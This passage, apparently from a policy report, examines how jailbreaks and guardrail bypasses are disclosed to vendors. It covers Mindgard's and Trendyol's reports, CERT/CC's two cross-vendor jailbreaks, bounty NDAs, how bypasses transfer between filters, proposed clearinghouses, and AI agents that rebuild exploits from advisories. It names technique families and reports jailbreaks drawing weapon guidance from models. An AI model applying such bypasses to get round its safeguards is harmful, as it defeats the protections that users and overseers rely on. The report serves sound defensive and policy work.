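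Mindgard published its notices without waiting for those mitigations. *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2024) appeared on 18 June, 106 days after the report on the moderation filter. *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024) followed on 24 June, 18 days after the report on Prompt Shield. On 11 March 2025, Mindgard told Meta about a way past Prompt Guard, Meta's downloadable filter, and it published *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025) two days later. All three notices describe the effect of the bypass but leave out the method. Mindgard gives no reason for the different waits, and they don't follow a fixed deadline like Google Project Zero's.

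*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) published the methods and tested them on six guardrails, including products from Microsoft and Meta. Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts* names the other suppliers as Nvidia, Protect AI and Vijil. It dates the first disclosure to February 2024 and the last to April 2025, and says all the vendors agreed to publication. Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledged the issues. None of the reports led to a CVE identifier, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

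This is the most encouraging record for separately supplied guardrails. One finder, Mindgard, reached several competing vendors, and none of them tried to stop the paper. But the process took 14 months, and the account is Mindgard's own. The company makes money by testing AI systems for weaknesses, so it benefits from publicity about guardrails that fail, though it also has reason to stay on good terms with large vendors.

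Meta's responses to other finders have varied. In July 2024 Robust Intelligence (2024), then an independent start-up, found a simple way past the original Prompt Guard. It contacted Meta's team, suggested countermeasures and filed the problem on the public GitHub issue page for Meta's models. Meta acknowledged the problem and began work on a fix, but anyone could read about the bypass on the issue page before the fix arrived.

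Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, used the formal route the following year. Its security engineers were considering LlamaFirewall, Meta's tool for coordinating several safety checks, for the company's own AI systems. They tried 100 attacks on it, and about half got through. They reported their initial findings to Meta on 5 May 2025, according to Cyber Security News' *Meta's Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Meta reviewed the report and closed it as "informative" on 3 June, without paying a bounty. Google closed a parallel report about one of the techniques as a duplicate, which implies that someone had already reported it.

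The label "informative" does not make clear why Meta closed a report. Meta's *Hacker Plus Program*, the terms of its loyalty scheme for finders, defines an informative report as one about an issue that poses little or no security risk. But Meta's listed reasons for closing reports as informative or not applicable also include that a report is out of scope, is really a feature request, or falls below the bar for a reward. Meta's examples of what its bounty covers include its apps, websites and headsets but none of its downloadable guardrails. For language models, Meta asks for reports of serious privacy or security problems, such as ways to extract training data.

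Meta's security team was more explicit in a reply that the blogger rizi85 reproduces. It wrote that methods for getting content past a model's safeguards earn no reward, so it would close the report as informative, and that such problems should go through a feedback form. That report concerned a model's own safeguards, while Trendyol's concerned LlamaFirewall. If Meta applied the same rule to Trendyol, it closed the report as informative because bypasses were outside the scope of the bounty, not because it judged that LlamaFirewall worked as intended. Trendyol could not tell which reason applied, or whether anyone planned to change the product.

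Microsoft and Meta treated similar reports differently. Microsoft gave a missed detection a severity rating and promised a fix, while Meta's bounty team classed one with the reports that need no security response. One reason may be that Microsoft can update its hosted filter for every customer, which Meta can't do with a free download.

### Reports about models

Finders who report bypasses of model developers' own safeguards have had some worse experiences, several of them with xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the chatbot Grok. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company's address for safety problems. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

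*Zero-click Grok data theft*, by the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack the company found in 2026 that could expose a Grok user's past conversations. Adversa reported it to xAI on 3 June. Security Affairs' *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* reports that xAI acknowledged the message but sent nothing further, and that the attack still worked shortly before publication. Adversa tried to coordinate the disclosure on 4 and 10 August but got no response, according to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*.

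Part of the trouble may be how xAI routes reports. According to its published contact file, xAI takes reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection at its safety team's address and reports of other security flaws through a paid bounty programme on HackerOne. Adversa's attack used the kind of technique the safety team handles, but it resulted in the theft of a user's data, which bounty programmes exist to prevent. A vendor that sorts reports by technique can easily send a serious flaw to the team least experienced in handling one. It is unknown whether that happened here.

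xAI has engaged with finders before, without much result. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes one who answered the company's questions about severity and impact for several weeks in 2024. xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a rating that earns no payment under its rules, and the finder published them to warn users.

The technique that worked on Grok also worked as a jailbreak on Google's Gemini. Adversa did not report this to Google, because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. The success rate against Gemini nevertheless fell sharply after June. Google may have noticed the problem on its own, or a general update may have removed it by accident.

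Google takes reports through its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of the options. One lets a user give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe. The other is a form for reporting content that is illegal in the user's country, though Google states that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. Vendors need examples of the method to retrain a classifier, and thumbs-down ratings are a weak substitute for those examples.

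Researchers sometimes decide that a report isn't worth making. *ADVERSA* (2026), which has no connection to the company Adversa AI, describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It withheld the exact prompts. It also did not notify the developers before publication, on the grounds that the framings that worked were already well known and not specific to one model. That is defensible if reports are only meant to reveal something new, but the developers lost a chance to learn that a known technique still worked on their current models. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) did notify OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, on 21 January 2026, and the disclosure process was still open when the paper was submitted.

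These cases show that a published address does not guarantee a reply, even to a report of a serious flaw. They cannot establish how often vendors ignore reports, because finders have more reason to write about a company that ignored them than about one that replied politely and fixed the flaw, and some of the finders sell security services.

### What finders have to sign

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get past their own safeguards and draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* through HackerOne to find universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. One of the programme's stated aims is to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

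To join Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty programme, a finder must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Neither restriction ends when the developer fixes the problem. An ordinary embargo, by contrast, lasts a few months at most and lets the finder talk privately to other affected parties during that time. It is unclear whether the two bounty agreements allow a finder even to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

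Some finders won't sign an NDA. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, has asked why anyone would accept one in order to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. When OpenAI announced a biological-risk bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News made similar objections, and one with relevant interests wrote that an NDA in this field was a lot to ask. A few comments aren't enough to estimate how many capable finders stay away, but those who do have no other direct and safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak to these developers.

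After the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate channel only for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the severity of the risk does.

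Researchers can also report some jailbreaks to 0DIN, an independent bounty program that covers widely used open and closed models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and others. However, the flaw must be in the model itself, not in the software around it, which may rule out bypasses of a separately supplied guardrail.

### Permission to test

People who test a model's safeguards can break the developer's rules before they find anything to report, because usage policies generally forbid attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Vendors can solve this with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who do security research in good faith. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI contain some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that don't.

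Meta promises not to sue over accidental or good-faith violations. It also waives any terms of service that conflict with research under its bounty rules, and if a third party sues a finder who followed those rules, Meta will make it known that it authorised the work. This safe harbour is generous, but the waiver applies only to in-scope products and authorised activities, so someone who tests for a flaw that the bounty excludes can't be sure of protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same problem across the industry, where developers exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes and legal protection for finders often comes with those programmes.

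People testing for bypasses have more freedom with a downloadable guardrail than with a hosted filter, which requires an account that the vendor can close. Trendyol's engineers, for example, could run LlamaFirewall on their own machines and attack it without sending anything to Meta's servers. The licence for either kind of product may add conditions, so a customer who plans to test a filter and publish the results should read it first.

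### Secrecy and liability

Vendors have a good reason to want some secrecy. If a finder publishes a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it, other people can use it to get dangerous information. Anthropic has also argued that developers need legitimate, well-paid channels, because a finder without one may be tempted to sell the jailbreak on a black market. On this view, an NDA is one of the conditions a finder accepts in order to use a paid channel.

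Vendors may also leave reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting the risks of their models, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company that answers a report admits that it knew about the flaw. If it fails to fix the flaw and somebody gets hurt, the correspondence may become evidence in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives developers a reason to ignore reports and to steer finders into programmes with NDAs. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash.

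That shows a general concern about liability but doesn't connect it to any particular unanswered email. A small or badly organised safety team would also leave emails unanswered. Liability also gives a company a reason to investigate, since a report it ignored is still a record, and arguably a more embarrassing one than a report it investigated. Barton-Cooper, a finder whom xAI ignored, and Gleave, who heads an organisation that tests models, also have an interest in the matter.

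Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to the safety argument is stronger than their case about motives. Danger to the public can justify silence until a fix arrives, but it doesn't justify forbidding a finder to say, a year after the fix, that the problem existed. They conclude that current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. Their proposal also addresses an objection developers could raise, that some material, such as instructions for making a weapon, stays dangerous after the model stops giving it out. An NDA could still cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers without waiting for permission.

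## Who should be told when one bypass works on many products?

To warn every affected company, a finder first has to work out which companies are affected. This was easy for the PDF bug because one company wrote the faulty code. But guardrails from different vendors may let the same input through even if they share no code. Researchers say a bypass "transfers" when it works, with little or no change, on products from different vendors. The more vendors it affects, the more people the finder needs to tell, and each extra recipient adds a risk.

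### Why different filters miss the same input

Many guardrails are general language models that the vendor has trained further to classify text. NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 both began as Llama models, so they probably represent a sentence in similar ways. If the base model treats a disguised request as harmless, the extra training may not correct that in either product.

Vendors also tend to train on similar data, because attack examples take time to write and public collections of them are free. A technique missing from those collections is likely to be missing from the training data of every filter that relies on them. Filters may also process text in similar ways before classifying it. Two filters that split words into the same tokens can fail on the same odd spacing, even if their vendors trained them on different examples.

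Knowing why a bypass works gives the finder some idea of who else to warn. A bypass that depends on spacing may also work on other filters that split text into tokens the same way, while one that exploits a gap in public training data could affect almost any vendor's product.

### How far bypasses transfer

Most of the direct evidence concerns language models' built-in safeguards. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 known jailbreak strategies on 20 open-weight models from three families, using 313 harmful requests. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. A jailbreak that was strong on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented text similarly, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

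Some pairs of dissimilar models also showed strong transfer, so a different base model doesn't guarantee safety. When the researchers made one model more like another, jailbreaks transferred better, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. But Angell and colleagues describe transfer in general as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially to models with heavy safety training.

A jailbreak can transfer between models of very different sizes. In one example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a prompt generated to attack a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also drew an unsafe response from a model with 125 million. This is only indirectly relevant to guardrails, which are usually small, because getting a small model to write something harmful is different from getting a small classifier to mislabel a request.

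*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Ai2 on 1,445 prompts. All ten did worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, as one would expect if their vendors had trained them on similar public data. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, but by only 6.5 percentage points for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models. A finder who got a new prompt past Qwen3Guard-8B therefore could not have assumed that it would also get past the Granite Guardian model.

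These scores show that the filters share a weakness for new material, but not how often the same prompt beats two of them. For that, one needs the transfer rate from filter A to filter B,

T(A→B) = P(B misses the input | A misses the input),

and something to compare it with. If B misses 60% of all attacks anyway, a transfer rate of 60% means only that B is a poor filter. The rate can also differ by direction, since a weak filter may miss nearly everything a strong one misses, but not the other way round.

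Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven research safeguards separately and recorded which harmful requests got through each one. For each pair of safeguards, they then calculated φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when the outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. Two independent runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard had a φ of 0.620, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. A high φ between two safeguards therefore does not by itself show that they share a weakness. For the 15 pairs that did not involve a separate guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and ten of them fell below the no-safeguard figure. The highest of all 21 pairs exceeded it by only 0.026.

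The researchers therefore found no evidence that any two of these safeguards failed together more than chance and easy requests would explain. This doesn't rule out transfer, because each safeguard faced its own attack, so the experiment couldn't show whether the same wording would get a harmful request past both. The result does mean that a finder who gets the same easy request past two products with different prompts hasn't shown that the products share a flaw.

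Results on current commercial models are also mixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple techniques that anyone can look up. Presumably the other two held up better against the same approach. The only reliable way to learn whether a bypass works on a product is to try it there. The vendor has the account and permission needed to do this, which a finder may lack.

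### Two jailbreaks, eight services

The best-documented attempt to warn many vendors at once is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). It covers chatbots protected by their developers' own safeguards, not by third-party guardrails. David Kuszmar reported the first jailbreak, which uses a fictional scenario, and Jacob Liddle reported the second, which uses questions about how the chatbot would refuse. Each worked on many services with nearly identical wording.

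The first jailbreak affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many systems.

CERT/CC notified most of the vendors on 6 March 2025, but two of them heard later.

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
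|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

CERT/CC published the note on 25 April, which gave X about a third as long to respond as the first five vendors. CERT/CC doesn't explain the late notices. It may have learned only later that Grok and Meta AI were affected, or it may have had trouble finding the right contact.

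Microsoft is missing from the vendor table, although the text lists its Copilot among the services affected by both jailbreaks. A reader can't tell whether CERT/CC told Microsoft by another route.

DeepSeek was the only vendor with a statement in the CERT/CC note. It said the internal details its chatbot appeared to reveal were hallucinations, so it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It also promised to keep improving the model's protections. The note's table marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but its text lists DeepSeek as affected. Both can be true if DeepSeek meant that a jailbreak doesn't count as a vulnerability, but a customer who read only the table would conclude that DeepSeek had resisted the attack.

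CERT/CC lists the other six vendors as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks and says it has received no statement from them. Yet in the note's section on solutions, it reports that several affected vendors responded and changed their services to stop the attack. Perhaps some vendors replied informally and did not want their answers published. CERT/CC doesn't specify which services changed, when they changed, or whether anyone tested them again.

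Even so, CERT/CC got two people's findings to at least seven competing companies, gave each company some private notice, and published on a date that no single vendor controlled. A lone finder would have struggled to do this. The public record of what the vendors did is much weaker, perhaps partly because CERT/CC designed its note format for software. The machine-readable version of another jailbreak note by Cullen, who also wrote VU#667211, carries a warning that such notes mainly identify affected vendors, not specific products, and support only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected". Customers configure guardrails differently, so a customer would learn little from either status.

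### What each extra recipient costs

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The trouble starts with leaks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each company told about a bypass has a 2% chance of leaking it before publication, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

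1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 13% for seven recipients and 64% for fifty. Google Project Zero keeps its reports from other affected organisations by default for this reason.

Leaving vendors out also does harm, because their customers stay exposed without knowing it. Telling one more vendor is worthwhile if the harm that vendor can prevent among its customers is greater than the added chance of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak would do everywhere. That favours telling large vendors early. A small vendor may not be worth telling when the bypass helps with weapons, but may easily be worth telling when attackers probably know the technique already.

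If a coordinator waits for every vendor to fix the bypass before publishing, the slowest vendor sets the date, and the fastest vendor's customers gain nothing from the delay. If each of seven vendors has an 80% chance of finishing its fix within a given period, independently of the others, the chance that all seven finish is 0.8⁷, or 21%. If the coordinator publishes before the slowest vendor finishes, that vendor's customers are exposed to a bypass that more people now know about. No date suits both groups of customers, though a vendor that has had fair notice has a weaker claim to more time.

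The recipients also compete with one another. A list of products that failed the same test is useful to a rival's sales team, and a vendor may hesitate to admit it is affected before its competitors do. This could help explain the empty spaces in VU#667211, although there is no direct evidence for this. Vendors may also worry that agreeing with rivals on what to fix and when to announce it could break competition law.

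Customers who run a downloadable guardrail are the hardest to reach. The vendor may have no record of who copied the weights, and some customers use a version that another company has modified and renamed. Customers nobody can identify will learn of the bypass from a public notice instead of a private warning, at the same time as attackers who didn't already know about it.

Examples of a bypass can help even a guardrail vendor whose current filter blocks them, which is one reason to tell more vendors than one would about a software bug. The vendor can use the examples to test the next version of its filter or train it on related attacks, whereas a company rarely benefits from hearing about a coding error that its own code doesn't contain.

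### One form for many recipients

The proposals for handling these reports grew out of a wider argument about what counts as a flaw. In 2024 researchers proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would extend coordinated disclosure from security vulnerabilities to other unwanted behaviour of AI models. A trial took place that year at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received a description of what the model should do, had to support their reports with statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

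That trial tested how people should report flaws in one system. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. It summarises a proposal by Longpre and others for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive standard reports and send them to the parties affected.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) explains how companies and agencies could subscribe to reports by tag. Meta might follow reports tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency might follow those about effects on cybersecurity. A guardrail vendor that builds on Llama could presumably follow the same tag and hear about problems its product had inherited from the model. The centre would have to check who subscribed, or attackers could sign up too.

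FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and refined early versions with 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, nine had a way to publish them, and three accepted anonymous reports. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

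Reporting forms discourage finders from notifying many organisations. They range from seven fields on OpenAI's page at the bounty platform Bugcrowd to 53 on a form run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a finder who wants to notify a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

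FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It suggests recipients based on the answers, but the finder chooses among developers, government agencies, coordinators such as CERT/CC and public incident databases. The system doesn't keep a copy, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of unfixed flaws from one place. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves.

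The team released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 as a working demonstration. At that stage it sent reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to accept them, so finders still had to contact most vendors separately.

FLARE-AI can send a report of a bypass to many companies, but it cannot by itself get them to agree on a date, settle a dispute about who is affected, or check a fix. A coordinator has to do that. Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC is based, describes how an organisation that receives a report could either deal with the flaw directly or coordinate the response among the affected vendors. When a bypass works on many products, the finder might do better to send the full report to CERT/CC first than to select every recipient on the FLARE-AI form. If everyone receives the full details at once, any of them could leak the bypass, and nobody would be coordinating the response.

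Easier reporting will probably also produce more reports that aren't worth reading. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in their prompts or outputs could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI-testing company Humane Intelligence, raised the same concern in an article carried by TraeAI, and added that such schemes need the backing of a credible authority. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives by Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer could provide some of that backing by requiring NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them.

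### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that does more than route reports. It would accept reports all year, check who the submitters are, and grade the jailbreaks by a common standard. It would then notify all affected AI developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, finders could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long fixes take.

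The clearinghouse would address several gaps in VU#667211. Everyone would get the same notice, and a vendor that never sent a public statement would still appear in the figures for its model. The clearinghouse would also help developers share fixes, for instance by hosting examples for training classifiers. Finders would not have to decide whether a bounty programme's NDA lets them warn a second developer.

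Developers may most dislike notifying governments at once, because it can lead to restrictions on their products, as happened with Claude Fable 5. After the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' finding, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to the related model after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the controls ended.

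Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but somebody should make it before a government acts against a single product. A clearinghouse that tested a jailbreak on several models could make the comparison sooner and would have less at stake in the result. Developers might still fear that joining would bring more frequent scrutiny from regulators, but staying out doesn't prevent a finder from going directly to the government.

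### Sharing among the largest developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has a private arrangement for exchanging jailbreaks. It announced the agreement, which all its member firms had signed, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* on 28 March 2025, while CERT/CC's embargo on VU#667211 was still running. The agreement is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example of these vulnerabilities.

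According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about safety measures by February 2026. The Forum had set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. These arrangements remove one of the main obstacles to cooperation between rivals. But the update gives no numbers, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share or how quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the Forum to publish how much members use the arrangements.

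The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its director told Congress in June (Meserole, 2026). DeepSeek, Mistral and X are not members, but CERT/CC lists them among the seven vendors notified about VU#667211. If a member had learned of the two jailbreaks in that advisory on its own and shared them through the Forum, nobody would have been obliged to tell those three companies.

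The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", so specialist guardrail vendors would wait longer. Five of the six current members, all except Anthropic, also supply guardrails that other companies can use. If they are allowed to train those products on the shared jailbreaks, they have an advantage over independent vendors, whose customers would be exposed to attacks that the larger companies already know about. The Forum describes the agreement in terms of frontier models, and it is unclear whether the agreement allows this.

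In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing, including with governments and cybersecurity experts. For now, a finder outside the member companies has no direct part in the arrangement. A member that receives the finder's report may pass it on, but the finder cannot make sure that it does.

### Does the US government's clearinghouse take jailbreaks?

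The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, told the Treasury and other agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered. The name suggests something close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, but section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse the job of coordinating scans for "software vulnerabilities", confirming them, and arranging for patches to reach the people who need them.

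The order never mentions jailbreaks or guardrails, and this part of it presents AI mainly as a tool for finding flaws in other software. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, dates the launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to 14 July. According to CyberScoop, the Treasury manages it, with contributions from other government departments, open-source software providers and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House's launch announcement (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to take in "cybersecurity vulnerabilities" from across industries, but did not mention jailbreaks.

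Anthropic has added to the confusion by promising in the same paragraph to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in the clearinghouse. It doesn't say there that it will send the notifications through the clearinghouse. The government could read "software vulnerabilities" broadly enough to include a guardrail bypass, since a guardrail is software and the order doesn't define the term. But the order describes work suited to code that somebody can scan and patch, so a finder should not assume that Gold Eagle would accept a bypass or know what to do with one.

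### Where guardrail vendors fit

None of these schemes reserves a place for companies that supply guardrails separately. The schemes differ considerably in how easily such a company could get a warning.

| Scheme | Who receives a report | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vendors that CERT/CC contacts | CERT/CC, in consultation with the finder and vendors | A note naming affected vendors |
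| FLARE-AI | Recipients the finder selects | The finder | Nothing automatically, though a chosen database may publish the report |
| Proposed jailbreak clearinghouse | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | The clearinghouse | The finder's account after the embargo, and statistics for each model |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms | The member that shares | General updates |
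| Gold Eagle | Agencies and participating companies | The Treasury, with other agencies | The order doesn't provide for public reports |

CERT/CC is the most open of the five, because it accepts reports about any vendor's system. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI the same way, but Zhu and colleagues present it as a tool for general-purpose AI systems, and a filter that only classifies text isn't one. The 32 organisations consulted include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and IBM, which all make guardrails, but no company that mainly sells them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write about frontier developers throughout, though their clearinghouse could also notify guardrail vendors if someone added them to its list.

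Telling filter vendors would be sensible even when the finder has tested only a chatbot. A customer may have bought a filter to stop the same jailbreak, and the vendor can't train the filter on examples it has never seen. The vendor needs only enough inputs to test and retrain the filter, not the harmful answers the jailbreak produced. A coordinator could leave those answers out of the vendor's copy, which would make a leak less damaging.

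Makers of guardrails derived from someone else's model may not hear about its weaknesses. Meta can tell NVIDIA about a weakness in Llama if the two companies are in touch, but a small firm that has retrained a downloaded filter may have no contact with the original developer. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through retraining and shared data. In the meantime, model-hosting sites could post a warning on the original model's page and on the pages of models that list it as their base. The warning would reach developers who return for updates, but not a company that copied the weights a year ago and hasn't checked the page since.

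## How much can be published before others can rebuild a bypass?

A warning on a model's public page reaches attackers as well as customers, so whoever writes it has to decide how much to say. Between silence and full publication are several levels of detail, each of which helps defenders and attackers by different amounts.

### A ladder of detail

A finder who has a bypass for a filter that many companies use could publish any of the following, listed from least to most detailed.

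| What the finder publishes | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | A reason to test, but no idea what to test for | A hint that searching may pay off |
| The product and the harm it allows | Customers can add a second filter or switch off a risky feature | A target |
| The family of technique, such as role-play or odd spelling | Customers and other vendors can test their own products for it | A much smaller search |
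| The method in prose | Vendors can write training examples, and researchers can judge how serious the problem is | Instructions that a person or a model can follow |
| A working input | Anyone with the same version and settings can check the claim, and later the fix | An attack to copy and a pattern for variants |
| An automated tool | Vendors and customers can retest every new version | Large numbers of variants, with little skill needed |

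If the vendor already has the working input from a private report, publishing it mostly helps customers who want to test their own settings, researchers who want to check the claim, and vendors the finder never contacted.

For a simple bypass, some of these levels are the same. If a filter fails on requests written in a particular language, naming the language reveals the method. But when a bypass requires a long automated search, an attacker who knows its family could still have weeks of work to do.

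### Why a description goes a long way

To exploit the bug in the PDF reader, an attacker has to install the right version, work out how the program arranges its memory, and write code that takes control without crashing it. A bypass usually needs much less engineering because the attack is text. The attacker writes something that matches the published description, sends it, and sees whether the filter blocks it.

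Cheap testing makes even a vague hint valuable. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose an attacker with no idea where to look succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A hundred attempts then give about a 10% chance of success. If knowing the family of technique raises the rate to one in twenty, the same hundred attempts give a 99% chance. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true chance would be lower, but knowing the family would still help a great deal.

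The attacker can use a language model to write the attempts, as Peng and colleagues did to produce their retraining examples.

Vendors of hosted filters have some protection, since they can notice a burst of near-identical attempts and close the account. Nobody can monitor an attacker who tests a downloaded filter on their own machine. In either case, an input that passes the filter may still fail to make the model behind it comply. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which scores how easily an attacker can get the "recipe" separately from the effort of turning it into an attack.

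### What AI agents do with software advisories

Researchers have measured reconstruction much more thoroughly for ordinary software. In an early experiment from 2024, Kang and colleagues gave AI agents descriptions of "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are public but not yet patched everywhere. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. The test set had only 15 vulnerabilities, according to *FORGE* (2026).

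Later tests were larger and often harder. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three agents on flaws in web applications. Giving the agents a description of the flaw roughly doubled the best success rate, from 13% to 25%.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, tested a more elaborate system on 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025. One group of agents gathers the advisory, the patch and the source code, and another installs the vulnerable version. A third writes an exploit, and a fourth writes a program to check that the exploit really works. The system reproduced 428 of the vulnerabilities, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77. For 54% of those 428, the advisory included no working example to copy. In an earlier project, human experts had spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours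 each. (Memory flaws are among the kinds the automated system found hardest, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable.)

Ullah and colleagues also tested how much information the system needed. They took 15 vulnerabilities that it could reliably reproduce with full information, then removed parts of the record. It still reproduced 11 without the security advisory, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the short public description. The description of one bug, which crashes a programming library, was a single sentence. The system rebuilt the exploit from that sentence in two attempts, which took 20 minutes and cost $4.50. When the system also had the patch, rebuilding the exploit took nine minutes and cost $0.67.

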